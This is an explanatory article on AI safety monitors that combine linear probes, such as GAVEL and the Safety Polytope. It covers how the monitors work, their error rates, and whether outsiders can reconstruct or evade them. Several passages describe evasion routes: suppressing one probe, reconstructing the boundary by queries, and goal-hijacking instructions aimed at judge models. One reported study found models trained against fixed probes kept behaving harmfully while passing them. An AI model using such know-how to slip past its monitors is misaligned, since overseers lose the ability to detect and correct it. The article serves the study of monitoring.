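# Monitors built from conjunctions of linear probes: whether they can be evaded or learned

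## What these monitors are and what it means to evade or learn one

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept, such as deception or a threat, from the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Some safety monitors combine several probes in a single rule. The rule may raise an alarm only when every probe fires, or it may set several limits and raise an alarm when any of them is exceeded. Either rule divides the space of the model's internal states into a region with flat sides and everything outside it.

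Such monitors take little compute to run and can target narrow kinds of misuse. But someone who sees only the alarms might work out the rule behind them, and someone, or the model itself, might continue the forbidden behaviour without triggering an alarm. These risks need separate treatment because a rule that is very hard to work out may still be easy to evade.

### Activations and linear probes

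A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, an activation typically has 3,000 to 8,000 entries, according to *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026). An activation *h* with *n* entries is a point in *n*-dimensional space.

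A linear probe multiplies each entry of *h* by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and fires if the sum reaches a threshold:

*w* · *h* ≥ *b*

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the threshold. The points where the sum equals *b* form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The weights set the direction the boundary faces, and changing *b* slides it without turning it. A linear probe fires on one side of its boundary, and the region on that side is called a halfspace.

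*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) credits Alain and Bengio with introducing probes. It describes the usual way to train one, which is to run the model over labelled passages, save the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression to them. Fitting adjusts the weights to make the sum high on positive examples and low on negative ones. For their harassment and violence probes, Tillman and Mossing used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand.

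Labels can also come from another model. In 2025 McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained a probe on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, those where a wrong answer could do real harm. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 examples and removed the ones that relied too heavily on words like "emergency". One version averages the activations over all tokens first, so the "point" it classifies represents a whole conversation. The probes needed about a million times less computation than comparable monitors that are themselves language models, because the chat model has to compute its activations anyway. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, likewise reports that linear probes add virtually no computation.

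A probe takes so little compute that a developer can run many at once. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running more than fifty on every interaction, and they note that a conversation that is both high-stakes and deceptive matters more than one that is only deceptive.

### Two ways to combine probes

An all-must-fire monitor takes *k* probes and flags an activation only when every one of them fires:

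*w*ᵢ · *h* ≥ *b*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *k*

The flagged region is the overlap of *k* halfspaces. Such an overlap is called a polytope, and here it may extend to infinity, unlike a cube. Each of its flat faces is called a facet and belongs to one probe.

Suppose activations had only two entries, *x* and *y*, so that each activation was a point on a plane. One probe fires when *x* ≥ 1, on or to the right of a vertical line. Another fires when *y* ≥ 1, on or above a horizontal line. A monitor that requires every probe to fire flags the region above and to the right of the corner (1, 1). If the developer adds a third probe that fires when *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the flagged region shrinks to a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Adding a probe to this kind of monitor can shrink the flagged region but never enlarge it.

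GAVEL is the closest working system to a monitor built from conjunctions of linear probes. Its rules join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, but it detects those concepts with one trained classifier over a stretch of text instead of a separate linear probe for each.

A safe-region monitor instead sets *k* limits of the form *w*ᵢ · *h* ≤ *b*ᵢ and flags any activation that breaks at least one, so the polytope is the unflagged region. On the same sheet of paper, the four limits *x* ≤ 1, *x* ≥ −1, *y* ≤ 1 and *y* ≥ −1 enclose a square around the origin, and the monitor flags everything outside it. The point (3, 0) breaks one limit, and (3, 3) breaks two. Adding a limit can enlarge the flagged region but cannot shrink it.

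The Safety Polytope in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) is a monitor of this kind, except that its facets are flat only after a small trained network transforms the activation. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) expresses the same safe region as a set of limits on *g*(*h*), where *h* is the activation and *g* is that transformation. In the space of raw activations, the facets may be curved.

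An all-must-fire monitor leaves *h* unflagged when at least one probe does not fire, that is, when *w*ᵢ · *h* < *b*ᵢ for some *i*. These unflagged points form a union of reversed halfspaces, the same shape as the region that a safe-region monitor flags (ignoring points exactly on a boundary). A method for learning one kind of monitor can therefore learn the other if "flagged" and "unflagged" are swapped on every example beforehand and in its predictions afterward. Swapping both doesn't change which predictions are wrong, so the error stays the same. *Recovering the Lowest Layer of Deep Networks with High Threshold Activations* (2019) uses this step in a proof to go from intersections of halfspaces to unions.

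Evasion has no such symmetry, because an evader only wants to go from flagged to unflagged. An evader at (2, 2) can escape the quarter-plane monitor by lowering *x* below 1 and leaving *y* alone, since that monitor flags an activation only when both probes fire. An evader at (3, 3) facing the square has to bring both entries back within their limits. Chen and colleagues solve this second problem for the defender. When an activation leaves the safe region, their method looks for the smallest change that satisfies every limit at once, and the model continues writing from the corrected activation.

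Evading a monitor means producing the monitored behaviour without being flagged, so moving the activation is not enough. If the change that stops the "threat" probe from firing also stops the model from making threats, the monitor has not been evaded. The shape of the polytope does not determine whether the behaviour persists.

### Who learns the monitor

People use "learn" for three activities here, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

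**The developer fits the monitor from data.** For an all-must-fire monitor, the developer can split this into *k* jobs, collecting labels for each concept and training each probe separately. A single halfspace is easy to learn. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that each labelled point becomes one linear inequality in the unknown weights and threshold, and that linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

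The developer of a safe-region monitor may have less information to train it with. Chen and colleagues had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which didn't specify which limit an unsafe example should break. Their training procedure requires safe examples to satisfy every limit by a margin and assigns each unsafe example to one limit that must exclude it.

An outsider reconstructs a monitor by using its verdicts to find a rule that predicts them well, whether or not that rule contains the original probes. The outsider sees one verdict per activation and never learns which probes fired. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, trace the long-standing difficulty to this "credit assignment problem". When a monitor requires all *k* probes to fire, the outsider can infer from a flag that they all did, but from a pass only that at least one did not. In the two-dimensional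 example, the monitor passes (0, 3) and (3, 0) for different reasons, but the outsider sees the same verdict for both.

**The monitored model adapts to the monitor** when developers use probe scores as a training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models with a penalty on the scores of harmfulness or dishonesty probes. One design used several probes and treated a token as harmful if any of them fired, which makes it a safe-region monitor. When the researchers left the probes fixed, the models' activations moved across the boundary while the harmful behaviour continued. Continually refitting the probes as the model changed improved the behaviour itself, and a freshly trained probe could still detect the concept afterwards.

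The training procedure in that experiment had access to the probes' weights and used gradient descent to lower their scores, so no one had to reconstruct a rule. A proof that verdicts reveal little about the weights therefore offers no protection in this case.

### What the learner can see

In the weakest form of access, the outsider receives random examples of activations with the monitor's verdict on each. The activations come from a source the outsider doesn't control, such as a log of ordinary traffic.

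When the outsider can choose queries, they pick a point, see whether the monitor flags it, and use the result to choose the next point.

Full knowledge of the weights means having every *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, so reconstruction is already complete and only evasion is left to study. The fixed-probe training runs just described are examples of this case.

Real outsiders seldom match any of these descriptions exactly. A customer of a chat service sends text, does not see the activations, and may not find out when the monitor flags it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can compute the activation for any text, but cannot count on finding a text that produces an arbitrary list of 4,000 numbers. The theorems assume the learner has access to the activations themselves.

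### PAC learning, proper learning and membership queries

Most of the theorems use a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and that is now known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. As Servedio sets it out, there is an unknown rule *f* from a known class, for instance all intersections of *k* halfspaces, and an unknown probability distribution *D* over points. The learner draws random points from *D*, sees the verdict of *f* on each, and outputs a rule *g* of its own. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

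Pr[*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from *D*

The error allowance ε is needed because the sample may miss rare points, and the failure allowance δ is needed because the sample may be unrepresentative. In the standard version, the learner must succeed for every distribution *D*.

Servedio's first example is a rule made of yes/no conditions. Suppose there are four features and the hidden rule is "feature 1 and feature 2". The learner starts by assuming that the rule demands all eight possible conditions, each feature present and each feature absent. If a flagged example has features 1 and 2 present and the others absent, it violates "1 absent", "2 absent", "3 present" and "4 present", so the learner removes those conditions. A flagged example with all four features present then removes "3 absent" and "4 absent", which leaves the correct rule. The general bound on the number of examples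 is (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)), where |*H*| is the number of candidate rules. With four features, about 180 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% (ε = 0.05) with 99% probability (δ = 0.01).

That case is easy partly because the learner sees each feature separately. An outsider facing a probe monitor sees thousands of raw numbers and has to find the directions the monitor's probes use.

When theorists call intersections of halfspaces hard to learn, they generally mean that learning them takes too much computation, since lack of data is usually not the obstacle. Servedio notes that a polynomial number of examples is enough even for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, if the learner has exponential time to search for a rule that fits.

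The PAC guarantee is also an average over *D*. A reconstructed rule with 1% error on everyday traffic could be wrong on all the unusual inputs an attacker would send, so reconstructing the monitor in this sense does not necessarily give an attacker a way to evade it.

A proper learner must output a rule of the same form as the target, which here means an intersection of halfspaces. An improper learner may output any rule that is quick to evaluate. This freedom can make learning much easier, as with rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is as hard as deciding whether a graph can be three-coloured, so Servedio concludes that no polynomial-time proper learner exists unless NP = RP, which most theorists think is false. But the same rule can be rewritten as a series of requirements, such as "A or C or E" and "A or C or F", all of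 which must hold. A learner can treat each "or" group as a single feature and run the striking-out method from the four-feature example in polynomial time. An outsider who wants to predict a monitor's verdicts does not need a proper learner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this class of rules to correct what it calls the common mistake of applying a hardness result for proper learners to all learners.

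In a membership query, the learner chooses a point and asks whether it is flagged. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines PAC learning with membership queries as ordinary PAC learning in which the learner can also query the value of *f* at any point. Suppose there are 1,000 switches and only three affect the verdict. The learner starts with one flagged setting and one unflagged setting, takes either one, flips half of the switches on which the two differ, and queries the result. The new setting and one of the original two must have opposite verdicts, and they differ on only half as many switches. Repeating this about ten times isolates one switch that matters, and a similar search finds the others. Servedio reports that no known algorithm that learns from random examples alone and works for every distribution beats brute force, which here means searching about 166 million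 possible sets of three switches.

The halving trick works on activations too. Given one flagged and one unflagged point, a learner can query the midpoint between them, keep the half with one flagged end and one unflagged end, and repeat. After ten queries, the learner knows a boundary point to within a thousandth of the original distance.

### Four positions

People who build combined monitors argue that a rule requiring several concepts together should flag fewer innocent conversations than one broad probe for "cybercrime" or "hate speech", and that a person can read the rule and change it. Rozenfeld and colleagues make this case at length.

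According to an argument from cryptography, the rule is hard to reconstruct from its verdicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the argument of Klivans and Sherstov, who showed that an intersection of sufficiently many halfspaces can carry out the decryption step of a lattice-based cryptosystem. An efficient learner for such intersections, proper or improper, would therefore break the cryptosystem.

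Other algorithms, however, do reconstruct such rules. Alman and colleagues learn any yes/no function of *k* halfspaces from random examples in time 2^(√*n* · (log *n*)^O(*k*)), which covers all-must-fire monitors, safe-region monitors and any mixture of AND, OR and NOT. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids the steep dependence on *k* when the data lie some distance from the boundary. Servedio describes a query algorithm that runs in essentially polynomial time. None of these results contradicts the hardness proofs. The dispute is over which assumptions fit a real monitor: how many probes it has, how close activations come to its boundary, and whether the outsider can choose which inputs to test.

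The remaining position is that an attacker can evade a monitor without reconstructing its boundary. The attacker needs only one point that the monitor doesn't flag and where the behaviour still occurs. Monitors that flag only when every probe fires look especially vulnerable, because an attacker could evade them by stopping any one probe from firing, and each probe a developer adds to cut false alarms gives the attacker another one to target.

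## The case for combining probes: fewer false alarms and readable rules

Developers usually train a safety detector on a large collection of harmful text with a broad label such as "cybercrime" or "misinformation". Rozenfeld and colleagues, who built GAVEL, argue that such a detector learns the topic along with the harm. If a developer trains one on hate speech to stop a model from writing racist content, it will also flag harmless conversations about ethnic cultures. They also show a chat in which a user asks ordinary questions about database queries. Every method they tested except GAVEL flagged the chat as malicious, probably because the assistant mentioned that some queries return arbitrary results.

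In their ICLR 2026 slides, Rozenfeld and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. They argue that harmful behaviour emerges from combinations of smaller patterns, which a single "harmful" label is too coarse to capture.

They also complain that a broad detector needs a new dataset and another round of training before a company can use it to forbid something specific, such as copying one firm's intellectual property. And when the detector makes a mistake, they say, nobody can tell which part of the conversation caused it.

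They model a better system on network security, where defenders write and exchange short detection rules for tools such as Snort (for intrusions) and YARA (for malware). SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports on GAVEL's presentation at the Black Hat security conference and describes the same goal, an open collection of rules that anyone can adopt. It also describes GAVEL as still a research project.

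### How GAVEL works

GAVEL's basic unit is the "cognitive element", a narrow thing the model is doing or discussing that a person can name. The published vocabulary has 23 elements. Seven are directives to the user, such as an instruction to click a link. Three are tasks, such as creating content, and six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human. The other seven are topics, such as taxation and personal information.

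For each element, the developer needs an "excitation dataset" of short texts that express it. Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 per element, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. Running the language model over these texts gave a weak signal, so they told the model to think about the named element while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. The datasets contain only text, so another developer can run them through a different model.

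The activations come from the attention part of each layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens. For Mistral-7B, the main test model, GAVEL joins the attention outputs from consecutive middle and later layers into one vector per token. When the researchers used hidden states from the same layers instead, average detection fell from 95.5% to 82.3%, and false alarms on harmless data rose from 1% to 20.4%.

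A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, then takes five tokens at a time and outputs a separate probability for each element. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, so several elements can be present at once. Each training example had only one label, yet 54% of the analysed dialogues had tokens where several elements passed their thresholds at once. Because the network is nonlinear, the region where an element passes its threshold need not be a halfspace.

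GAVEL next builds a "presence vector", which has a 1 for each element that the network detected at least once in a window of recent tokens and a 0 for each that it didn't. In the experiments, the window usually spanned the whole conversation. An attempt to build trust in the first message and a request for payment in the tenth can therefore trigger a rule together, even if no single activation shows both.

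A rule joins elements with AND, OR and NOT, and specifies an action to take when that condition holds. GAVEL can stop the model, replace its reply with a prepared one, or alter its activations, though the researchers tested only detection. None of their nine rules uses NOT.

Their rule for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information or clicking malicious links) is:

Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information)

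Suppose a user asks for a text message that appears to come from a bank and contains a link. The model is creating content, and the content includes an instruction to click, so the presence vector has a 1 for both elements and the rule fires. A request for a blog post about bread gives a 1 for Create Content only, so the rule doesn't fire. It also doesn't fire when the model tells a user which button to click in a settings menu, because the model isn't creating content.

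Anyone who can read the rule can also find where it fails. For example, an invitation to a school fair with a "click here to register" link meets the condition. The developer could add "AND Threaten" so that the rule no longer flags the invitation, but it would then miss every phishing message that offers a prize and makes no threat.

If each element had its own linear probe and the window were a single token, this rule would be the same as three pairs joined by OR: Create Content AND Click/Enter, Create Content AND Provide/Give, and Create Content AND Personal Information. The flagged region would be a union of three polytopes with two facets each.

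### What AND and OR do to errors

Suppose a developer has three probes. Each fires on 90% of misuse and on 5% of innocent conversations, and their errors are independent. If all three must fire, the rates multiply:

- Detection: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%
- False alarms: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

If any one may fire, the monitor misses misuse only when all three probes miss it, and passes an innocent conversation only when all three stay silent:

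- Detection: 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 99.9%
- False alarms: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 14.3%

Misuse is rare, so the false-alarm rate largely determines how many alarms a reviewer has to read. The table applies these rates to a million conversations, 100 of which are misuse.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Misuse caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 90% | 5% | 90 | 49,995 |
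| All three fire | 72.9% | 0.0125% | 73 | 125 |
| At least two fire | 97.2% | 0.725% | 97 | 7,249 |
| At least one fires | 99.9% | 14.3% | 100 | 142,611 |

With one probe, about one alarm in 560 is real. When all three must fire, more than a third are.

Joining probes with AND also lowers detection. The monitor that requires all three probes to fire misses 27 cases of misuse, compared with 10 for a single probe, and each added probe increases the loss. Ten such probes joined by AND would catch only 35% of misuse. For three probes to catch 90% together, each would have to catch about 96.5% by itself.

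Builders address this by joining several combinations with OR. For example, the rule "at least two fire" means "A and B, or A and C, or B and C". It detects more than the single probe and raises fewer false alarms. GAVEL's rule for romance scams requires Engage Emotionally, at least one of eight elements for directives and payment, and either Build Trust or Masquerade as Human. Any of the 16 resulting combinations triggers the rule.

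This helps only where there are alternatives. Engage Emotionally appears in all 16 combinations, so if its probe catches 90% of romance scams, the rule can't catch more than 90%, however many other elements the developer adds inside the brackets. To catch more, the developer needs a separate rule that doesn't depend on emotional language. Each extra rule adds its own false alarms, but the combined rate is at most the sum of the separate rates.

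Developers can also make AND less strict. Rozenfeld and colleagues score a rule with *k* required elements by multiplying the *k* probabilities and taking the *k*th root. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43. A rule that requires at least 0.5 from every element would not flag this conversation, but a developer who wants to catch more cases could flag it by setting the score threshold at 0.4.

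The 0.0125% false-alarm rate applies to innocent conversations that contain none of the three concepts. If an innocent conversation contains two of them, the probes for those two each correctly fire 90% of the time, and only the third probe has to be wrong to cause a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4%, which is 324 times higher. The rate would also rise if the probes tended to err on the same conversations. A fair test of the builders' claim therefore needs innocent conversations that resemble misuse.

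### GAVEL's results

Rozenfeld and colleagues built such a test. It covers nine kinds of misuse, from phishing and malicious database queries to racist content and tax scams. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations and 500 innocent ones on closely related subjects. Fifty of each 150 were reserved for setting thresholds. The innocent set for racism, for example, has questions about the culture and history of ethnic groups. Each conversation has 7 to 18 exchanges, and GPT-5 checked them all.

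The table gives averages over the nine categories. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of innocent conversations that the monitor does not flag.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 96% | below 0.5% |
| Classifier for broad misuse categories, on activations | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta's moderation model) | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69% | 0% |
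| CAST (one direction in activation space per category) | 59% | 60% |

The broad activation classifier is the most useful comparison because it also works on attention outputs and differs mainly in learning whole categories of misuse rather than narrow elements. It flagged 35% of the innocent conversations related to phishing and 12% of those related to elections, but at most 1% for each of the three kinds of scam. Using narrow elements greatly reduced false alarms in a few categories but made little difference to them in others.

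GAVEL's own rate also varies between experiments. For e-commerce scams it is zero in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in the experiment on attention outputs.

The advantage disappears on ordinary conversations. The researchers ran GAVEL on 1,000 harmless dialogues from two public collections, UltraChat and DialogSum. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the UltraChat dialogues and 0.8% of the DialogSum dialogues, while the broad activation classifier flagged 3% and 0%. Most of a chatbot's traffic is harmless, so a monitor that flags one in eleven harmless conversations would be hard to deploy.

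The long window may be part of the cause, since each element can fire at every token. An element that fires wrongly on one token in 10,000, independently each time, will do so at least once in 18% of 2,000-token conversations. The long window also helps detection, because a scammer who makes threats throughout a conversation can be detected at many points. False alarms from different rules also accumulate, because a deployed monitor checks every rule on every conversation.

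The researchers also tested GAVEL against attempts to disguise misuse, and compared it with GPT-4 as a judge of the text. On undisguised conversations, GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL. They then tried three tactics:

- **Misdirection** buries the harmful output in harmless chatter. GPT-4's detection of phishing fell from 98% to 55%, and its detection of tax scams from 96% to zero. GAVEL still caught at least 86% in every category.
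- **Goal hijacking** plants instructions that tell the judging model to ignore its guidelines. GPT-4 caught only 12% of e-commerce scams, against 90% for GAVEL, whose detector doesn't follow instructions.
- **Evasion** tells the model under watch that someone is monitoring it and that it should reach its goal undetected. GAVEL caught at least 95% in eight categories, but its detection of tax scams dropped from 86% to 71%, while GPT-4 caught 91%.

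Misdirection and hijacking exploit weaknesses of monitors that judge text, so GAVEL's strong results against them are unsurprising. The evasion test is closer to an attack on GAVEL, but its attacker didn't try to suppress particular elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues call such suppression a "CE-level jailbreak" and leave testing it to future work. They expect it to be difficult because, for example, a tax scam would work less well without threats.

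Another test used a model that gave medical advice while covertly promoting a particular service. The rule required three things: healthcare as the topic, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-playing. Each of these is common in legitimate conversations, so none is enough on its own to identify the misconduct. GAVEL caught 73% of 250 such covertly promotional conversations and flagged 1% of 100 innocent ones. GPT-4 caught 24% and raised no false alarms.

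### Reading and changing the rules

When a GAVEL rule fires, the developer can see which elements satisfied it and at which tokens. In a simulated tax scam, the detector identified the elements Taxation and Build Trust in English, Spanish and Mandarin, despite being trained only on English texts. Detection remained effective across languages in the four categories tested. Compared with English, the detection rate in Mandarin was lower for phishing (86% against 95%) and higher for tax scams (98% against 86%).

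Readable rules let an auditor check the logic, but the auditor still has to trust the network that decides whether each element is present. An auditor who took the element Threaten in its everyday sense would also misjudge what the rule covers, because GAVEL's definition includes warnings of legal or tax consequences and "urgent escalation".

A developer can change a rule without retraining the detector if it already recognizes all the elements in the new rule. Adding "AND Threaten" to the phishing rule means editing one line. A new element, such as impersonating a bank, needs its own excitation dataset and a newly trained detector, though the language model stays the same. Running the detector adds 0.21 milliseconds to the roughly 32 milliseconds that Mistral-7B takes to generate a token.

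The hardest part is choosing how narrow to make the elements. If they are too narrow, a rule has to list every variant of the behaviour, and if they are too broad, the false alarms return. Rozenfeld and colleagues advise starting from one concrete misuse, such as automating a particular phone scam, then picking a few elements that capture it, and then writing the rule.

They also released a tool in which language models do this work from a written description. On samples from existing safety datasets, its rules caught 76% of phishing guidance, 97% of political-risk cases, and 91% and 98% of two kinds of hate speech. The researchers give only detection rates for these tests, and a rule that flagged everything would score 100% on that measure.

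### The Safety Polytope

Chen and colleagues' Safety Polytope also uses several linear limits, but it is meant to correct unsafe activations (steering) as well as detect them. It needs only "safe" and "unsafe" labels for training, so nobody has to name the concepts beforehand.

The training method comes from the Convex Polytope Machine, which Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues introduced in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine* (2014) for tasks such as detecting malicious web addresses. They observed that a single flat boundary can often separate two classes in a high-dimensional space, but may pass very close to some of the points, so new examples near it easily fall on the wrong side. This is likely when the positive examples come from several sources and form separate clusters. Using a separate boundary for each cluster can keep a wider margin.

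In the notation of a safe-region monitor, let *e*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*(*h*) − *b*ₖ be the amount by which an activation exceeds limit *k*. It is negative when the activation is within the limit. Training minimises a sum of penalties that depend on a required margin κ:

- Each safe example adds max(0, κ + *e*ₖ) for every limit *k*.
- Each unsafe example adds max(0, κ − *e*ₓ) for one assigned limit *x*.

Suppose the limits form a square, at 1 and −1 in each direction, with no transformation *g* and with κ set to 0.5. A safe example at (0.8, 0) is within the limit *x* ≤ 1 by only 0.2, so it adds a penalty of 0.3. It is within the other three limits by more than 0.5, so it adds nothing for them. An unsafe example at (1.2, 0), assigned to the same limit, exceeds it by 0.2 and also adds 0.3. An unsafe example at (3, 0) exceeds it by 2 and adds nothing. Training adjusts the limits to reduce the total penalty,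 while further terms discourage large weights.

The difficult step is deciding which limit should exclude each unsafe example. With the right assignments, the problem would split into separate, easy searches, each for a single wide-margin boundary. Kantchelian and colleagues found that assigning each example to the limit it exceeds most, the natural choice, led to poor solutions in which a few boundaries handled nearly all the positive examples and the rest did nothing. They added a procedure that reassigns examples when the distribution becomes too uneven, and Chen and colleagues adopted it. Many facets in the Safety Polytope still rarely respond to any unsafe training example.

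The transformation *g*, which Chen and colleagues call the concept encoder, turns an activation into 16,384 numbers and replaces the negative ones with zero. A penalty during training pushes most of the others towards zero too. This is meant to separate concepts that share entries of the raw activation. The encoder reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on Ministral-8B from 51.5% to 1.7%, but brought no improvement for Qwen2-1.5B.

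Steering only approximates the smallest correction, since the method takes 100 small steps towards it.

Chen and colleagues compared the polytope with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with about as many parameters. They used each as a classifier and then as a guide for steering against nine attack methods. The attack columns below show averages over the nine methods.

| Model | Polytope accuracy | MLP accuracy | Attack success, undefended | With polytope steering | With MLP steering |
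|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.24% | 97.28% | 12.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.82% | 92.90% | 55.8% | 3.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 83.96% | 87.56% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 16.4% |

The polytope was a less accurate classifier for all three models but a better guide for steering. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the originals. However, Chen and colleagues observed that steering often made Ministral-8B's replies to attacks incoherent, which may be why some of those attacks failed.

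Steering's effect on one strong attack, Adaptive Attack, also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For each model, the researchers took training data from three of the most effective attack methods, but never from Adaptive Attack, which they kept for evaluation. Steering cut Adaptive Attack's success rate from 60% to 2% on Llama2-7B and from 100% to 14% on Ministral-8B, but on Qwen2-1.5B the attack succeeded every time, with or without steering. None of the other eight attacks succeeded more than 1.5% of the time against the steered Qwen2-1.5B.

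Chen and colleagues also tried the polytope as a plain alarm that makes the model output "Sorry" as soon as an activation breaks any limit. Attacks on Ministral-8B then almost never succeeded, but its MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to chance. The other two models lost less than two points. False alarms can therefore sharply reduce a model's accuracy when breaking any limit at any token triggers a refusal. The builders' argument about false alarms applies to rules that require several concepts together, so it doesn't support a safe-region monitor.

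Adding limits improved overall classification only modestly. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 labelled examples in 14 categories of harm, accuracy for Llama2-7B across all categories combined rose from 81.2% with one limit to 82.2% with the full polytope. The gain was much larger for misinformation, from 55% to 75.5%, while for drug abuse one limit did as well as any larger number. Protection against attacks kept improving up to about 20 limits for Llama2-7B and 30 for the other two models.

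Chen and colleagues tested what the facets had learned by hiding words in sentences about child abuse and measuring how each facet's response changed. One facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another mainly to bullying, and a third to sexual content and, more weakly, to words about abuse. The training labels contained none of these categories. But a person has to work out after training what each facet detects, and some facets mix several concepts. In GAVEL, a developer can write a rule that blocks tax scams, whereas with the Safety Polytope the developer can only add examples of tax scams to the training data and check afterwards whether any facet has learned to exclude them.

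## The case that the rule is hard to reconstruct from its verdicts

An outsider with a working copy of a monitor could try thousands of disguises on the copy and send only a successful one to the real system. The developer would never see the failed attempts. The argument that verdicts alone won't yield such a copy has two premises:

1. No efficient algorithm can learn intersections of *k* halfspaces from labelled examples.
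2. An outsider who could reconstruct any all-must-fire monitor from its verdicts would have such an algorithm.

It follows that no efficient outsider can reconstruct every such monitor. Swapping "flagged" and "unflagged" extends the conclusion to safe-region monitors.

Theorists have proved several versions of the first premise, which differ in the number of halfspaces, the kind of data and the unproved assumption they rely on. They were studying the limits of learning algorithms, so applying their theorems to the security of a monitor requires a separate inference.

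### Credit assignment with two probes

Suppose a monitor flags an activation when probes A and B both fire, and an outsider has 10,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged examples. If the outsider also knew which probe did not fire on each unflagged example, they could learn the probes one at a time. Linear programming would find a halfspace that contains the flagged examples and excludes those on which A did not fire, and a second run would do the same for B. But the outsider has only the verdicts, so they face the credit assignment problem of working out which probe did not fire on each unflagged example. Theorists name this problem after Eric Baum, who worked on it around 1990.

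In two dimensions, the outsider could solve the problem by brute force. A straight line can divide 10,000 points in at most about 100 million ways, and a computer can try them all. In 4,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide the same number of points in more than 2^9,000 ways.

One of the two probes alone always approximates the rule fairly well. On every unflagged example at least one probe does not fire, so one of the two does not fire on at least half of them. That probe alone classifies all the flagged examples and at least half of the unflagged ones correctly, for an error of at most 25%. But an outsider would have trouble finding such a halfspace. Linear programming finds a halfspace when some halfspace fits every example, and there may be none here. Finding a good but imperfect halfspace is much harder, and Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness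 of Learning*, are among those who proved this under cryptographic assumptions.

Researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for learning an intersection of two halfspaces from arbitrary data, but they also have no strong evidence that one is impossible (Tiegel, 2026, *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*).

### Hardness for two halfspaces

The oldest results apply to proper learners, which must output a rule of the same form as the one they are learning. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any intersection of two halfspaces fits a given set of labelled points. An efficient proper learner could be used to solve this problem, so none exists unless NP = RP.

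Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket strengthened the result in 2008. They let the learner output any yes/no function of a fixed number of halfspaces, such as 50 of them joined by AND, OR and NOT, and required only an error slightly below 50%. No polynomial-time learner can achieve even this unless NP = RP. The proof uses worst-case data points, constructed to encode a hard problem.

An outsider can get around both results by using another kind of rule, such as a neural network or a polynomial. Daniely and Vardi explain that this freedom makes it very difficult to use NP-hardness to prove that learning is hard, which would probably take a major breakthrough in complexity theory. All the known lower bounds for unrestricted learners therefore rely on assumptions from cryptography or about the difficulty of random problems.

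Another approach is to use polynomials, which can sometimes turn two halfspaces into one. For example, the limits *x* ≤ 1 and *x* ≥ −1 together are equivalent to *x*² ≤ 1, so a learner who adds *x*² as an extra entry has only one linear limit to find, which linear programming can do. The general method adds every product of up to *D* entries and then looks for one halfspace in the larger space. With 4,000 entries, *D* = 2 gives about 8 million features, which is manageable, but *D* = 10 gives about 3 × 10^29.

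Alexander Sherstov proved that *D* sometimes has to be very large. For points with *n* yes/no entries, some pairs of halfspaces have an intersection that a polynomial can represent only if its degree grows in proportion to *n*, written Ω(*n*). At that degree, the method takes time exponential in *n*. Sherstov's bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to this method. The algorithm that Alman and colleagues published in 2026 is faster than 2^Ω(*n*) on such rules.

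### Klivans and Sherstov: decryption as a learning problem

In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov gave a hardness result that covers learners with any form of output. They relied on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it.

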